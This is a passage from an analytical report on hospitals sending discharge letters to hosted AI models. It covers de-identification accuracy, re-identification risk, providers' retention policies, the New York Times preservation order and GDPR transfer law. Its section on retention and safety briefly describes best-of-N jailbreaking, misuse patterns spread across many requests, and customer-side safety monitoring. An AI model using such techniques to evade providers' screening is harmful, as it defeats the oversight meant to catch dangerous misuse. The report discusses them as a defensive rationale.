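The argument relies on the factual claim that the host cannot link the letter to a person. That claim can be tested, and a recent Italian case suggests it should not be taken for granted. IQVIA, a health data company, kept a database on about one million patients of 800 general practitioners and used it for studies, some commissioned by drug companies. It claimed the data were anonymous.

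The Italian data protection authority disagreed and fined IQVIA's Italian subsidiary €7 million in September 2026, as the EDPB's *Italian DPA fines IQVIA EUR 7 000 000 for unlawful processing* reports. Each patient had a permanent code that, together with year of birth, sex, diagnoses, prescriptions and location, allowed IQVIA to follow individuals over time and made it possible to single them out. The database, which a specialist company had sold as anonymous, also still contained directly identifying information on about 3,370 patients, or roughly 34 in every 10,000.

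Researchers have tested tools that remove identifiers from clinical notes. The important figure is recall, the share of real identifiers that the tool finds, because a tool with low recall leaves names in the notes. Precision is the share of removed items that really were identifiers, and a tool with low precision deletes medical content.

Altalla', Abdalla, Altamimi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating GPT models for clinical note de-identification*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 remove identifiers without giving it worked examples. Its precision was about 99% and its recall about 83%, so nearly everything it removed was an identifier, but it missed about one identifier in six. Kocaman, Santas, Gul and colleagues (2025) compared commercial tools on 48 expert-annotated documents in *Can Zero-Shot Commercial APIs Deliver Regulatory-Grade Clinical Text DeIdentification?* Specialised software sold by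 the researchers' own company had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 96%, compared with 91% for Microsoft's Azure service, 83% for Amazon's and 79% for GPT-4o. The ranking deserves some caution because of this conflict of interest and the small number of documents.

Developers have since replaced both OpenAI models with much stronger ones, which probably miss fewer identifiers. But to have a hosted model remove identifiers, the hospital has to send it the letter with the name still in it, which is the disclosure it was trying to avoid. The hospital therefore has to remove them on its own machines or use a host that already has a contract covering PHI or personal data.

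A tool that misses only a small share of names can still leave names in many letters, because a name usually appears several times in each letter. If a letter mentions the patient's name five times and the tool finds each mention with 99% probability, independently of the others, the chance that it catches all five is 0.99 to the fifth power, or about 95.1%. In 10,000 such letters, about 490 would still contain the patient's name.

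| Recall for names | Letters in 10,000 that keep a name, if misses are independent | The same, if a missed name is missed all five times |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2,262 | 500 |
| 99% | 490 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 50 | 10 |

Real tools fall somewhere between the two columns, because software that misses an unusual surname once is likely to miss it again. The calculation leaves out addresses, telephone numbers and the names of relatives, and including them would make the result worse.

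A hospital has an advantage over the researchers because it knows which patient each letter is about. Ordinary software can take the name, birth date and record number from the patient's file and delete every exact match. A more advanced tool then has to find only the rarer, harder cases, such as a misspelled surname, a nickname or "her daughter Anna". This should greatly reduce the error rate, but not to zero. The EDPB treats a dataset that mixes personal and anonymous data as personal data in its entirety unless the organisation handles the two parts separately. The hospital can't separate out the letters with a missed name because it doesn't know which ones they are.

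### Recognising a patient without her name

Removing every name from a prompt would still leave the medical details. The EDPB's draft sets three criteria for anonymity: no record is unique, nobody can link the records with other information about the same person, and nobody can draw specific and meaningful conclusions about an individual from them. Data that fails one of these criteria may still be anonymous, but it needs further analysis.

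Even with the name removed from the discharge letter, a woman of 67 with heart failure, four other diagnoses, seven drugs at particular doses and a nine-day hospital stay is probably the only such patient in the hospital's records. The EDPB notes that re-identification works best on detailed records about individuals, and a discharge letter is one. But to identify her, someone would also need another source that connects those details with a name.

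In *DIRI*, Morris, Campion, Nutheti and colleagues (2025) used three tools to remove identifiers from notes at Weill Cornell Medicine in New York, then had a language model try to match each note to its patient. The best tool masked every identifier the researchers had found, and the model still matched 9% of the notes correctly. This attack needs a set of candidate patients to choose from. A hospital employee or a thief who has stolen the hospital's records would have one, but a host normally would not. The 9% is therefore better evidence about the risk from a leak than about whether the host could identify patients in ordinary use.

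Other people are also getting better at identifying someone from text that does not name them. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka, Swanson and colleagues (2026) used language models to match pseudonymous online profiles with one another and with real people. When 90% of the proposed matches were correct, their best method found up to 68% of the true matches, and the best older method found almost none. Online profiles reveal hobbies, jobs and opinions that a discharge letter leaves out, so the 68% figure does not apply to hospital letters. But patients write about their illnesses on forums and fundraising pages, which a model can search far faster than a person can.

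The EDPB expects AI agents to cut the time and cost of re-identification further. It also says that a holder's lack of motive to identify people does not make data safe, because motives change and identification can happen by accident. Depending on the circumstances, the assessment of whether someone could be identified covers rogue employees and criminals who break in, as well as the organisation itself.

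A large host may also hold more data to compare the letter with than a hospital assumes. Suppose the heart-failure patient pastes her own letter into a consumer chatbot, and the same company runs the model that her hospital uses. The company holds the letter twice, once with a code and once under her email address, and the two versions share most of their sentences. The company also knows from the hospital's account which town to look in. Strict separation of the two services' data may make a match very unlikely, but the hospital would have to find out whether that separation exists before it called the letter anonymous.

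Some of the risk comes from how the hospital designs its codes. IQVIA's permanent codes linked all of a patient's records over the years. With very little extra work, a hospital can create a new random code for each letter, so that the host cannot use it to link this year's admission to last year's, and delete the code once the software has put the name back into the summary.

### What cleaning does to the answer

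Deleting text can also make the model's answer worse. Siyan, Raghuram, Khattab and colleagues (2025) measured the trade-off between privacy and quality for ordinary chatbot requests in *PAPILLON*. A smaller model on the user's side rewrote each request before it went to a stronger hosted one. Their best version kept the quality high for 85.5% of requests, but 7.5% of the private information still leaked. Few of the requests resembled a discharge letter, so the result is weak evidence about medical summaries, though it shows that removing private information can lower quality and still be incomplete.

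Removing the name should do little harm to the heart-failure letter. Once the software has put the name back, a summary for the family doctor reads the same whether the model saw "Mrs Huber" or "patient 7719". The main risk is that the tool removes other information by mistake. Several diseases are named after people, such as Parkinson's, Addison's and Hodgkin's, and a poor tool may remove these too. With a precision of 99.25% and 20 removals per letter, 10,000 letters would lose about 1,500 items that were not identifiers. Most of these losses would be harmless, but one might be a diagnosis.

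Dates need more care than names because the intervals between them can be clinically important. If a patient's potassium rose five days after she started a new drug, the model cannot work out that interval when the software has replaced both dates with the same blank. Counting days from admission preserves the interval and removes the calendar date. When exact timing over several years matters, as in a summary of a whole chart, an American hospital may do better with Expert Determination than with Safe Harbor, and a European hospital may have to leave the dates in and rely on its contract with the host.

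## How long the host keeps prompts and outputs

How long the host keeps a letter matters more when the letter has to be sent with identifying details still in it. A thief can't copy a letter that the host never stored, and a court can't demand it. Hosts make several different promises about storage, and customers often confuse them.

### Arrangements that sound alike

Hosts most commonly promise not to train on customer data, but this promise does not limit storage. Since March 2023, OpenAI has not trained on API data unless the customer opts in, but it still writes prompts and outputs to its abuse-monitoring logs by default.

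Modified abuse monitoring, a setting that OpenAI must approve, keeps the text of prompts and outputs out of OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs. Features can still store text that they need in order to work, which OpenAI calls "application state". The Responses API, one of OpenAI's two main interfaces for ordinary prompts, saves each exchange for at least 30 days unless the hospital's software sets "store" to false. A hospital can therefore satisfy its business associate agreement (BAA) with this setting and still leave every discharge letter on OpenAI's servers for a month or more.

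Zero data retention also keeps the text out of the abuse logs, and it forces the "store" option to false even if the software sets it to true. Anthropic enables zero data retention separately for each customer account, so a second account that the hospital opens for another department is not covered automatically.

Default retention periods differ between services, even those from the same company. Anthropic calls its most capable models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, Covered Models.

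| Service | Default storage of prompts and outputs | What can last longer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days in abuse logs; the Responses API also saves the exchange for at least 30 days | Text that OpenAI must keep by law or needs to protect its services or other people |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | The whole term of the contract, unless the hospital sets a shorter period or a user deletes the chat | Deleted chats, for up to 30 more days |
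| Claude API, most models | None, according to Anthropic | Text flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, for up to two years |
| Claude API, Covered Models | 30 days | Flagged text, for up to two years |
| Covered Models on Amazon Bedrock or Google's Agent Platform | 30 days, held by the cloud provider | Depends on the provider's terms |

In its March 2026 guide, the source for the ChatGPT Enterprise default, OpenAI makes customers responsible for deleting what they no longer need. A hospital ward that summarises letters in the chat window would build up a second archive of patient records without anyone deciding to create one.

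Anthropic's documentation is somewhat unclear about whether the company keeps conversations with its ordinary models by default. According to the documentation, conversation content is not retained by default, but the setting that turns storage on for a workspace is labelled "Standard data retention (30-day retention)". A hospital that wants no storage should get zero data retention in writing rather than rely on the default.

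### What zero retention leaves out

Zero data retention does not cover features that cannot work without storage, such as uploaded files, saved conversations and overnight batches. OpenAI keeps a batch of discharge letters until the hospital deletes it. Anthropic's zero-retention setting, unlike its HIPAA setting, allows requests that use these features, and the data is then kept for the feature's own storage period. A programmer who switches the letters to batch processing to save money could lose this protection without seeing an error message.

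Zero retention also does not cover OpenAI's encrypted cache or anything that outside tools store. When a customer asks Claude to answer in a fixed format, Anthropic caches the description of that format for up to 24 hours. It warns customers not to put patient information in the description, which a hospital might do by listing a patient's drugs as the permitted answers. OpenAI's background mode, which lets software collect a slow answer later, keeps the response on disk for about ten minutes.

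OpenAI also scans images for child sexual abuse material and keeps any that its software flags for human review, regardless of the customer's retention setting. This doesn't affect typed letters, but it could affect a children's hospital that sends clinical photographs, because software may not reliably distinguish a medical image from an abusive one.

Safety flags are the most important exception to zero retention for text. Both companies still keep the results of their automatic checks, and Anthropic may also keep flagged prompts and outputs for up to two years. OpenAI may, after written notice, withdraw a customer's zero retention for particular models and replace it with one of two arrangements. Under the first, it stores the text encrypted and does not allow human review unless the law requires it. Under the second, meant for investigating or preventing severe risks, it may store flagged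 text and have people read it.

### Duties to delete and duties to keep

The GDPR's principle of storage limitation, in Article 5, allows organisations to keep personal data in identifiable form only as long as the purpose requires. The model writes its summary in seconds, so the host needs another purpose for storing the letter for 30 days, usually detecting misuse. OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2024) listed abuse monitoring among the things OpenAI does on the customer's behalf. A hospital that accepts such a clause probably has to justify the 30 days itself, because a controller is responsible for how long its processor keeps data.

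A host's own rules can also conflict with its duty to delete the data when the service ends. If Anthropic's software flags a letter about an overdose and the Vienna hospital that sent it ends its contract a month later, Anthropic's policy could let it keep the letter for another 23 months. But only EU or national law can justify keeping it after the contract ends.

Patients can ask for erasure under Article 17, and the hospital normally has one month to respond. It will usually refuse to erase the medical record, because the right does not apply where the law obliges the hospital to keep the data. German hospitals, for example, must keep treatment records for ten years after the treatment ends. That duty covers only the hospital's own record, so it does not justify keeping another copy in the host's log. The hospital would have to ask the host to delete that copy, which could be hard to find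 if the hospital had replaced the patient's name with a code and then discarded the code. An ordinary 30-day log will often expire before the hospital's month is up, but the host keeps flagged text longer.

Hospitals also need evidence of what the model did. Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. Software that triages emergency patients is high-risk, but a tool that only summarises letters probably isn't. Even where the law doesn't require logs, a hospital accused of passing on a wrong diuretic dose would want to know what the model wrote and what the doctor changed.

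A hospital can reconcile these duties by keeping the records itself and having the host keep nothing. The letter and the approved summary stay in the patient's record for as long as national law requires. The hospital also keeps a separate log of who requested each summary, when, and from which model, along with the first draft, and deletes the log after a shorter period. If a patient asks where her data is, the hospital can answer from its own systems.

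This leaves the hospital with no other copy if its own log fails. The log also contains health data, so it needs the same access controls as the patient record. OpenAI's terms already require the hospital to do its own monitoring and backups, so the extra work is smaller than it first appears.

### The New York Times preservation order

In 2025 OpenAI stopped deleting many customers' data for more than four months because of a copyright lawsuit. The New York Times and other news publishers were suing the company and wanted it to keep ChatGPT's outputs as possible evidence. In January the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused to order wholesale preservation, but she asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected to a "carte blanche" demand and pointed to users' wishes and privacy laws around the world.

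By May OpenAI still had not told the court whether it would set those chats aside. On 13 May, Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, therefore ordered it to preserve and segregate, until further notice, all output logs it would otherwise delete. The order applied even where a user had requested deletion or a privacy law might require it.

OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider, and she declined. It then appealed to the district judge, Sidney Stein, who upheld the order on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that Stein considered it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they are infringing copyright. A few users may do that, but the order also preserved chats that people had deleted because they were about their health.

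According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and API customers not using zero-retention endpoints. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise or ChatGPT Edu. OpenAI put the saved data in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could access.

OpenAI stores Enterprise chats, but they were exempt because Wang clarified on 27 May that her order excluded them. Another judge might have decided differently. Zero-retention customers were exempt because OpenAI had no copies of their prompts to preserve. A court could conceivably order a host to start recording, but Wang's order covered only logs that OpenAI would otherwise delete.

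OpenAI and the publishers agreed to end OpenAI's continuing duty to preserve logs as of 26 September. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), signed on 9 October, required OpenAI to keep the logs it had already saved, except those from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. OpenAI also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to about 90 listed web domains, mostly those of news sites, wherever the users were.

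Suppose a Vienna hospital with an ordinary API account sent the heart-failure letter on 20 May 2025. OpenAI would normally have deleted its logged copy by 19 June, but the order required it to keep the copy until late September. OpenAI would have had to keep the same letter from an Ohio hospital even after the agreement. On 22 October 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had locked away the remaining data, from April to September, and was not handing it to the Times or the court "at this time".

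The publishers did obtain other chats. In November 2025 OpenAI said it would appeal an order to produce 20 million randomly sampled conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, but would comply in the meantime. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the sample excluded business and API customers. These chats predate the preservation order, so they came from OpenAI's ordinary storage. If a doctor pasted a letter into a personal account in 2024 and never deleted the chat, it could be in the sample. The chance is well under 1%, because the court heard that OpenAI held "many, many billions" of conversations.

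The preservation order probably did not affect American hospitals that followed the rules, because OpenAI's older BAA required zero-retention endpoints. Anthropic also used to require zero retention for customers who needed HIPAA terms. Both companies have since relaxed this requirement, so a similar order today could cover letters that a hospital stored with its host as its BAA allowed.

### The safety case for keeping logs

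Hosts argue that they need to store some data to catch dangerous misuse. Anthropic introduced 30-day storage for its most capable models on 9 June 2026, and its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the reasons. In best-of-N jailbreaking, someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through, and each may look harmless alone. Espionage and extortion campaigns may also be detectable only when software compares many requests. Stolen logins are another problem, which concerns hospitals directly because a thief using a hospital's access key looks like the hospital until the pattern of use changes.

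Customers objected strongly. *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a consultant who works closely with Anthropic describing an "almost allergic reaction". Microsoft was among the companies that restricted internal use of the models, according to *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026). The GDPR allows a processor to store data for a limited time if the purpose justifies it, so Willing's claim that storing proprietary data breaches GDPR requirements is too sweeping. A hospital would still have to explain why a host should use its discharge letters to detect espionage.

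A host can instead screen each request automatically and store nothing. OpenAI already does this for zero-retention customers. The screening catches a plain request for malicious software, but it cannot catch a pattern of misuse spread over a week of requests. OpenAI concedes this in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), so this objection to storing nothing is more than an excuse for collecting data.

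OpenAI and Anthropic now propose to leave the log of prompts and outputs with the customer. Under OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, the text stays on infrastructure that the customer controls, and automated systems look for patterns across related requests. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert, though customers can choose to share the text if they want to appeal. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar system, in which the customer can store the log in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of traffic and sends alerts to the customer, whose staff review them.

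This arrangement suits a hospital well. Its staff already owe patients a duty of confidence, and they can tell more easily than a host's reviewer that a letter listing lethal doses describes an overdose. The arrangement works much less well when the customer is dishonest, since someone planning an attack will not act on alerts about it. The host then has to rely on the limited signal it receives and on choosing carefully which customers get the arrangement. The scanning software also has to read the letters in some form, so the customer's key does not by itself prevent the host from seeing the text.

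Anthropic planned to introduce its system in phases from autumn 2026. Until the system is available, Anthropic lets eligible customers use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications, but it may withdraw this option. A hospital that relies on the option for its discharge process should have a fallback model.

### Checking the promise

A hospital can check which retention setting it has. OpenAI shows approved customers a Data Retention tab, where each project can follow the organisation's setting or have its own. A project set to "None" returns to ordinary logging even if the rest of the organisation has zero retention, so the hospital should check its list of projects regularly. Anthropic tells customers to look at their contract or ask their account representative. Customers can also test the setting indirectly, because an API request to Claude Fable 5 normally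 returns an error if the workspace has zero data retention.

These checks confirm the setting, but they don't show what the host's computers do with a letter after answering. An engineer can send a letter about an invented patient and try to retrieve it the next day, but a failed attempt doesn't rule out a copy that only the host can open.

Outside auditors can see more. OpenAI displays certifications for information security and privacy management (ISO 27001 and ISO 27701) and a SOC 2 badge, which refers to an accountant's report on a company's controls. Such audits check, usually from samples, whether the company has suitable procedures and follows them. They do not trace one hospital's letters. The hospital should ask for the full report and look for tests of deletion. For letters the host acknowledges keeping, access logs can help. Anthropic logs each time a reviewer opens retained text,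 the reviewer cannot alter that log, and eligible customers can obtain access logs of their own.

Technical proof would be better than any of these. Tetali argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that encryption, confidential computing and attestation give stronger and more auditable guarantees than policy alone. Tetali leads OpenAI's work on such systems and so has an interest in the conclusion, but also lists unsolved problems, including software updates and appeals.

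A host that follows its own rules can still receive an order like Wang's. OpenAI published its explanation on 5 June 2025, 23 days after the order, so customers who had not followed the lawsuit could have sent letters for three weeks believing that the 30-day limit still applied. A hospital that lets its host store anything should ask for a contract term requiring prompt notice of any legal hold, where the law permits it, because its account settings would look the same during a hold.

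## Where the data goes and which governments can reach it

A judge in New York could stop OpenAI from deleting a Vienna hospital's letters because OpenAI is an American company that held copies of them. Chapter V of the GDPR addresses this kind of exposure by restricting transfers of personal data out of the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), so that people keep an equivalent level of protection when their data leaves.

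### What counts as a transfer

Under EDPB guidelines, processing counts as an international transfer if it meets three conditions. The GDPR must apply to the sender (the exporter) for that processing. The exporter must send the data, or make it available, to a separate controller or processor (the importer). The importer must be in a third country (one outside the EEA), whether or not the GDPR also applies to the importer.

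A doctor from the Vienna hospital does not cause a transfer when she opens the discharge letter on her laptop at a conference in Boston, because she is part of the hospital. Sending the letter to a host in Boston is a transfer. So is letting a support company in Boston log in to a server in Vienna and see the letter, even though no file leaves the building.

A host can store the letter in one country, run the model in another and be subject to the law of a third. The letter is stored wherever the host keeps its logs, uploaded files and cached values, and the machine that runs the model may be on another continent. The law that binds the host depends more on the company than on where its machines are. A government can give orders to a company that is established or does business on its territory, and can often reach data held by the company's foreign subsidiaries.

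A host's promise of "data residency" may cover only where data is stored. Microsoft's "global" deployments on Azure, for example, keep stored data in the geography the customer chose but may run the model in any region where Microsoft offers it. Its "data zone" deployments for Europe also keep processing inside the EU. OpenAI lists regional storage and regional processing as separate features, and has offered only storage in some regions. A hospital should therefore ask where the host stores data, where it processes data, and where the staff who can log in are located.

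### The routes that Chapter V allows

An adequacy decision is a ruling by the European Commission that a country, or part of its economy, protects personal data to a standard essentially equivalent to the EU's. Data can then go there without further transfer safeguards. The decision for the US covers only companies that have joined the EU-US Data Privacy Framework by certifying to the Department of Commerce that they follow the framework's principles. If the host is one of them, the Vienna hospital can send the letter to Virginia much as it could send it to Munich. The hospital still needs a processing contract, a legal basis and appropriate security, and must keep checking that the decision and the host's certification remain valid.

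Without an adequacy decision, exporters mostly use standard contractual clauses, contract terms that the Commission publishes and the parties may not weaken. The host promises to follow the hospital's instructions, tell the hospital about government demands for the data where the law allows, and challenge demands it has reason to consider unlawful. Patients can enforce many of the clauses themselves. But the clauses do not bind the host's government, so the CJEU held in 2020 that exporters using them must also examine the law of the destination country.

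Under the EDPB's *Recommendations 01/2020 on measures that supplement transfer tools* (2021), the exporter maps where the data will go, including to sub-processors, and identifies its legal tool for the transfer. It then examines whether the destination's laws or practices undermine that tool. This step is usually called a transfer impact assessment. If they do undermine it, the exporter adds supplementary measures that close the gap, or it stops the transfer. It documents its reasons and repeats the assessment at suitable intervals.

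For the discharge letter, the hospital would consider the purpose, the sensitivity of health data, whether the letter travels in plain text, and which authorities could obtain it with or without the host's knowledge. One relevant US law is section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress must renew periodically. It lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad through US companies without a court order for each person. According to the EDPB, companies under this law must turn over imported data in their possession, custody or control, and this duty may extend to encryption keys.

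Even if a law of this kind goes too far by EU standards, the exporter may proceed without extra measures if it can show that it has no reason to believe authorities will apply the law to its data and its importer. The Vienna hospital would have trouble showing this for all its patients' letters. An intelligence agency is unlikely to want a letter about one woman's diuretics, but the hospital sends every patient's letter, and its patients include diplomats and staff of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

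Article 49 adds exceptions for particular situations. If the heart-failure patient collapses on holiday in Florida and cannot give consent, the Vienna hospital may send her letter to the doctors there to protect her vital interests. The EDPB says these exceptions must not become the rule, so the hospital cannot rely on them to have every letter summarised in the US.

### The dispute over the EU-US Data Privacy Framework

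The current framework for EU-US data transfers is the third. The CJEU struck down Safe Harbor in 2015 and Privacy Shield in 2020 because US surveillance practices fell short of EU standards for privacy and redress, according to WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025). Both cases began with complaints by the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems.

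In October 2022 President Biden issued Executive Order 14086, which strengthened privacy safeguards in electronic intelligence gathering. The Attorney General then issued a regulation creating the Data Protection Review Court, an executive-branch body that reviews complaints from Europeans about that surveillance. The European Commission based its 2023 adequacy decision on these changes, as eucrim's *General Court Confirms Adequacy of U.S. Data Protection* explains.

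Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. He argued that the review court depended on the executive and that US agencies could collect data in bulk without prior authorisation. The General Court dismissed his case on 3 September 2025. It noted that only the Attorney General can dismiss the review court's judges, and only for cause, according to PPC Land's *EU court dismisses challenge to US Data Privacy Framework in Latombe case*. It held that judicial review after the fact is enough for bulk collection. It added that the Commission can amend or repeal its decision if American protections weaken, as Agence Europe's *General Court dismisses action seeking annulment of transatlantic framework* reports.

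The General Court assessed US law as it stood in 2023. EU Law Analysis (2025), a legal blog, objects that the CJEU had previously assessed adequacy decisions based on the situation at the time of the appeal. The date matters because, for example, the Trump administration removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board in January 2025. The board oversees how intelligence agencies respect privacy, and the 2023 adequacy decision had relied partly on it.

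Latombe appealed to the CJEU on 31 October 2025 on four grounds (*Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe*, Official Journal of the European Union, 2025). He contests the General Court's findings on the dismissal of the review court's judges and on bulk collection, and he objects to the President's power to secretly update the list of purposes for bulk collection. He also argues that the review court is not a tribunal "established by law". The General Court had considered it enough that the text creating the review court contains adequate safeguards, whatever kind of text it is. Latombe's objection is reasonable, since an Attorney General who wanted to dismiss a judge could first change the regulation that protects the judge.

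The framework also depends on the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, which enforces the promises that companies make when they join. While the appeal was pending, the US Supreme Court upheld President Trump's removal without cause of an FTC commissioner, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter. Its decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, on 29 June 2026, overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that allowed Congress to protect commissioners from such dismissal. The Court reasoned that the FTC "unquestionably exercises executive power" and that the President must therefore control it.

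A month later, the EDPB's chair, Anu Talus, asked the European Commission to assess closely whether the ruling affects the 2023 adequacy decision (Talus, 2026, *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*). Under Article 45 of the GDPR, an effective independent supervisory authority is a key element of adequacy, and the decision expressly mentions that the President may remove FTC commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The campaign group founded by Schrems, noyb (2026), points out that the decision refers to the FTC more than 250 times. It argues that no other American body could replace the FTC, because the ruling exposes other federal agencies to the same presidential control.

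*EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) reports that officials in charge of the framework on both sides rejected these concerns at a conference in November 2026. Alex Greenstein, who directs the framework at the Department of Commerce, said the FTC could still police companies' commitments and was obliged to. He added that complaints rarely reach the FTC because they go first to the company, an independent dispute body and binding arbitration. Louisa Klingvall, of the European Commission, said the matter was under "ongoing assessment". She said the ruling mainly concerns the commercial side of the framework rather than government access to data, and does not affect the GDPR's other transfer tools.

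Greenstein's answer covers the FTC's powers, but the agency's independence also matters under Article 45. Commissioners whom the President can dismiss at will might hesitate to act against a company the President favours, even if the FTC keeps all its powers. Klingvall's distinction is more persuasive, because the FTC offers little protection to a hospital worried about American intelligence agencies.

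There is a separate dispute over whether the ruling also undermines the review court. In the opinion piece *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data transfer redress*, Propp, Swire and a co-author (2026) argue that it does not. The Supreme Court dealt with limits that Congress had placed on the President, while the review court's protections come from rules the executive imposed on itself. Those rules are easier to defend under the US constitution, but also easier for the executive to withdraw.

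In *Supreme Court Decision Raises New Questions for EU-US Data Transfers* (2026), Skadden considers the Commission unlikely to repeal its decision and sees the CJEU as the greater threat. As of mid-November, the CJEU had not ruled on Latombe's appeal. If it agrees with the General Court that only the situation in 2023 counts, the Slaughter ruling should matter little in that case. Schrems has announced a new complaint that would raise the ruling directly, but he had not filed it by mid-November. More than 3,700 organisations now participate in the framework, so many contracts depend on the outcome.

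### What a hospital can fall back on

When the CJEU struck down Privacy Shield in 2020, it allowed no transition period. A hospital relying on the current framework should therefore have a contract that brings standard contractual clauses into force if the adequacy decision ends. If the hospital's contract is with the host's Irish subsidiary, the subsidiary signs the clauses with its American parent, and the hospital should ask to see them. Large companies can also use binding corporate rules, a group-wide privacy code that regulators approve in advance, but a hospital cannot set these up for its host.

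How well the clauses would work depends on why the framework fell. If the CJEU objected only to the FTC's loss of independence, the clauses would keep most of their value, because European regulators and courts enforce them. If it found that the review court offered no real redress, or that bulk collection went too far, the hospital would find the same defect in its transfer impact assessment, because the safeguards in Executive Order 14086 protect data sent under both the clauses and the framework. The hospital would then need a technical measure that keeps the letter from American agencies.

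### When the host has to read the letter

The EDPB's recommendations describe five situations in which it considers a technical measure effective. Only one of them offers much help with a summary.

| Measure | Main condition | Use for summarising the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption before sending, as for a backup | Only the hospital, or someone it trusts in a country with equivalent protection, holds the keys | None, because the model has to work on readable text |
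| Pseudonymisation | The hospital alone can match the code, and foreign authorities could not identify the patient even with their own information | Possible, if the medical details do not give her away |
| Encryption on the way | Up-to-date protocols that withstand the foreign authorities | Protects the journey only |
| A protected recipient | Foreign law exempts the recipient from access, for example because of medical secrecy | Could cover a foreign doctor, but hardly a model host |
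| Splitting the data between processors in different countries | No processor can learn anything from its own part | Much too slow for a large language model |

The EDPB's recommendations also describe cases where it found no effective measure. Use Case 6 covers a cloud provider or other processor that needs the data in readable form to do its work, in a country whose authorities have powers of access that go beyond what is necessary and proportionate in a democratic society and that apply to the transfer in practice. Given the state of the art, the EDPB said it was "incapable of envisioning an effective technical measure" to stop such access from infringing people's rights. Encrypting the connection and the disks is not enough if the importer holds the keys.

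A hosted model closely fits this description, since the host has to read the letter and normally holds the keys. A strict reading of Use Case 6 would have barred European hospitals from using most American cloud services for health records after 2020. But the EDPB's conclusion applies only if the foreign law is excessive and reaches the transfer in practice.

The Commission has decided that American law adequately protects data sent to US hosts certified under the framework, so the hospital need not consider Use Case 6 when using one. If the CJEU ruled against US surveillance law, Use Case 6 would immediately apply to these hosts too. It already applies to hosts in countries that have no adequacy decision and give their security services wide access to data.

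The technical part of the conclusion predates most of the technology in question. The EDPB wrote in 2021 that it did not rule out future methods that would achieve the same purpose without access to readable data. Confidential computing is the obvious candidate, but a regulator would want to know whether a government could order the host to change the software running in the protected memory or hand over a key that defeats the protection.

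Zero data retention is a weaker protection. It leaves a government few stored letters to demand, but the host still handles every letter in readable form, and the EDPB also considers the possibility that authorities gain access to the processing facilities. An order to collect future letters would not depend on the host having stored earlier ones.

Pseudonymisation is the measure a hospital can use now, but it must pass a demanding test. The EDPB warns that foreign agencies may hold records of a patient's use of online services, which they could compare with the letter. Matching an unusual set of diagnoses with searches for the drugs in the letter could be enough to identify her. The software also has to remove every name, because any letter in which it misses one falls back into Use Case 6.

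### Servers in Frankfurt

Many hosts offer to keep all data in Europe to avoid the GDPR's transfer rules. Those rules still apply in full if the host is a US company whose engineers can log in to its Frankfurt servers, because access from abroad is itself a transfer.

In the EDPB's view, the hospital makes no transfer if it contracts with the host's European subsidiary, and the subsidiary processes the letters only in the EU and gives nobody outside the EU access, not even its parent company. Foreign law may still bind the subsidiary, however. If the subsidiary hands over a letter to a foreign authority, that disclosure is a transfer. If it does so against the hospital's instructions, it also becomes a controller in its own right. The hospital must consider this before choosing the host, because a processor that may have to obey foreign orders is less reliable.

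The law customers worry about most is the US CLOUD Act, which Congress passed in 2018 after Microsoft refused to hand over emails stored in Ireland. It requires providers of communication and remote computing services to disclose data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it. Remote computing means storing or processing data for the public, which describes a model host well. The duty therefore applies even if the server is in Frankfurt, though whether an American parent controls its subsidiary's data may depend on how the group divides access.

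The CLOUD Act is narrower than section 702. It is used in criminal investigations of particular people or accounts, and prosecutors normally need a judge's warrant to obtain the content of messages. It also covers only data the company already has, so zero data retention protects well against it. Still, in June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, the legal affairs director of Microsoft France, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the American government without French approval. Carniaux said he could not, but added that it had never happened.

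Article 48 of the GDPR seems to forbid disclosing personal data on a foreign court's order. It makes such an order enforceable in the EU only if the order rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025) add that a foreign request alone is not a legal basis for disclosing data. The company also needs a legal basis under Article 6 and a ground for the transfer under Chapter V. A processor that receives such a request must inform the controller without undue delay, unless EU or national law prohibits this.

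However, Article 48 covers orders addressed to companies in the EU. American prosecutors can address the parent company in Seattle instead, and the parent can then ask its German subsidiary for the letter. The guidelines place this case outside Article 48. Sending the letter is still a transfer, so the subsidiary has to comply with Article 6 and Chapter V, and the hospital keeps some legal protection. But the group may face contempt of court in the US if it refuses and a GDPR fine if it complies, and the hospital cannot predict which it will risk.

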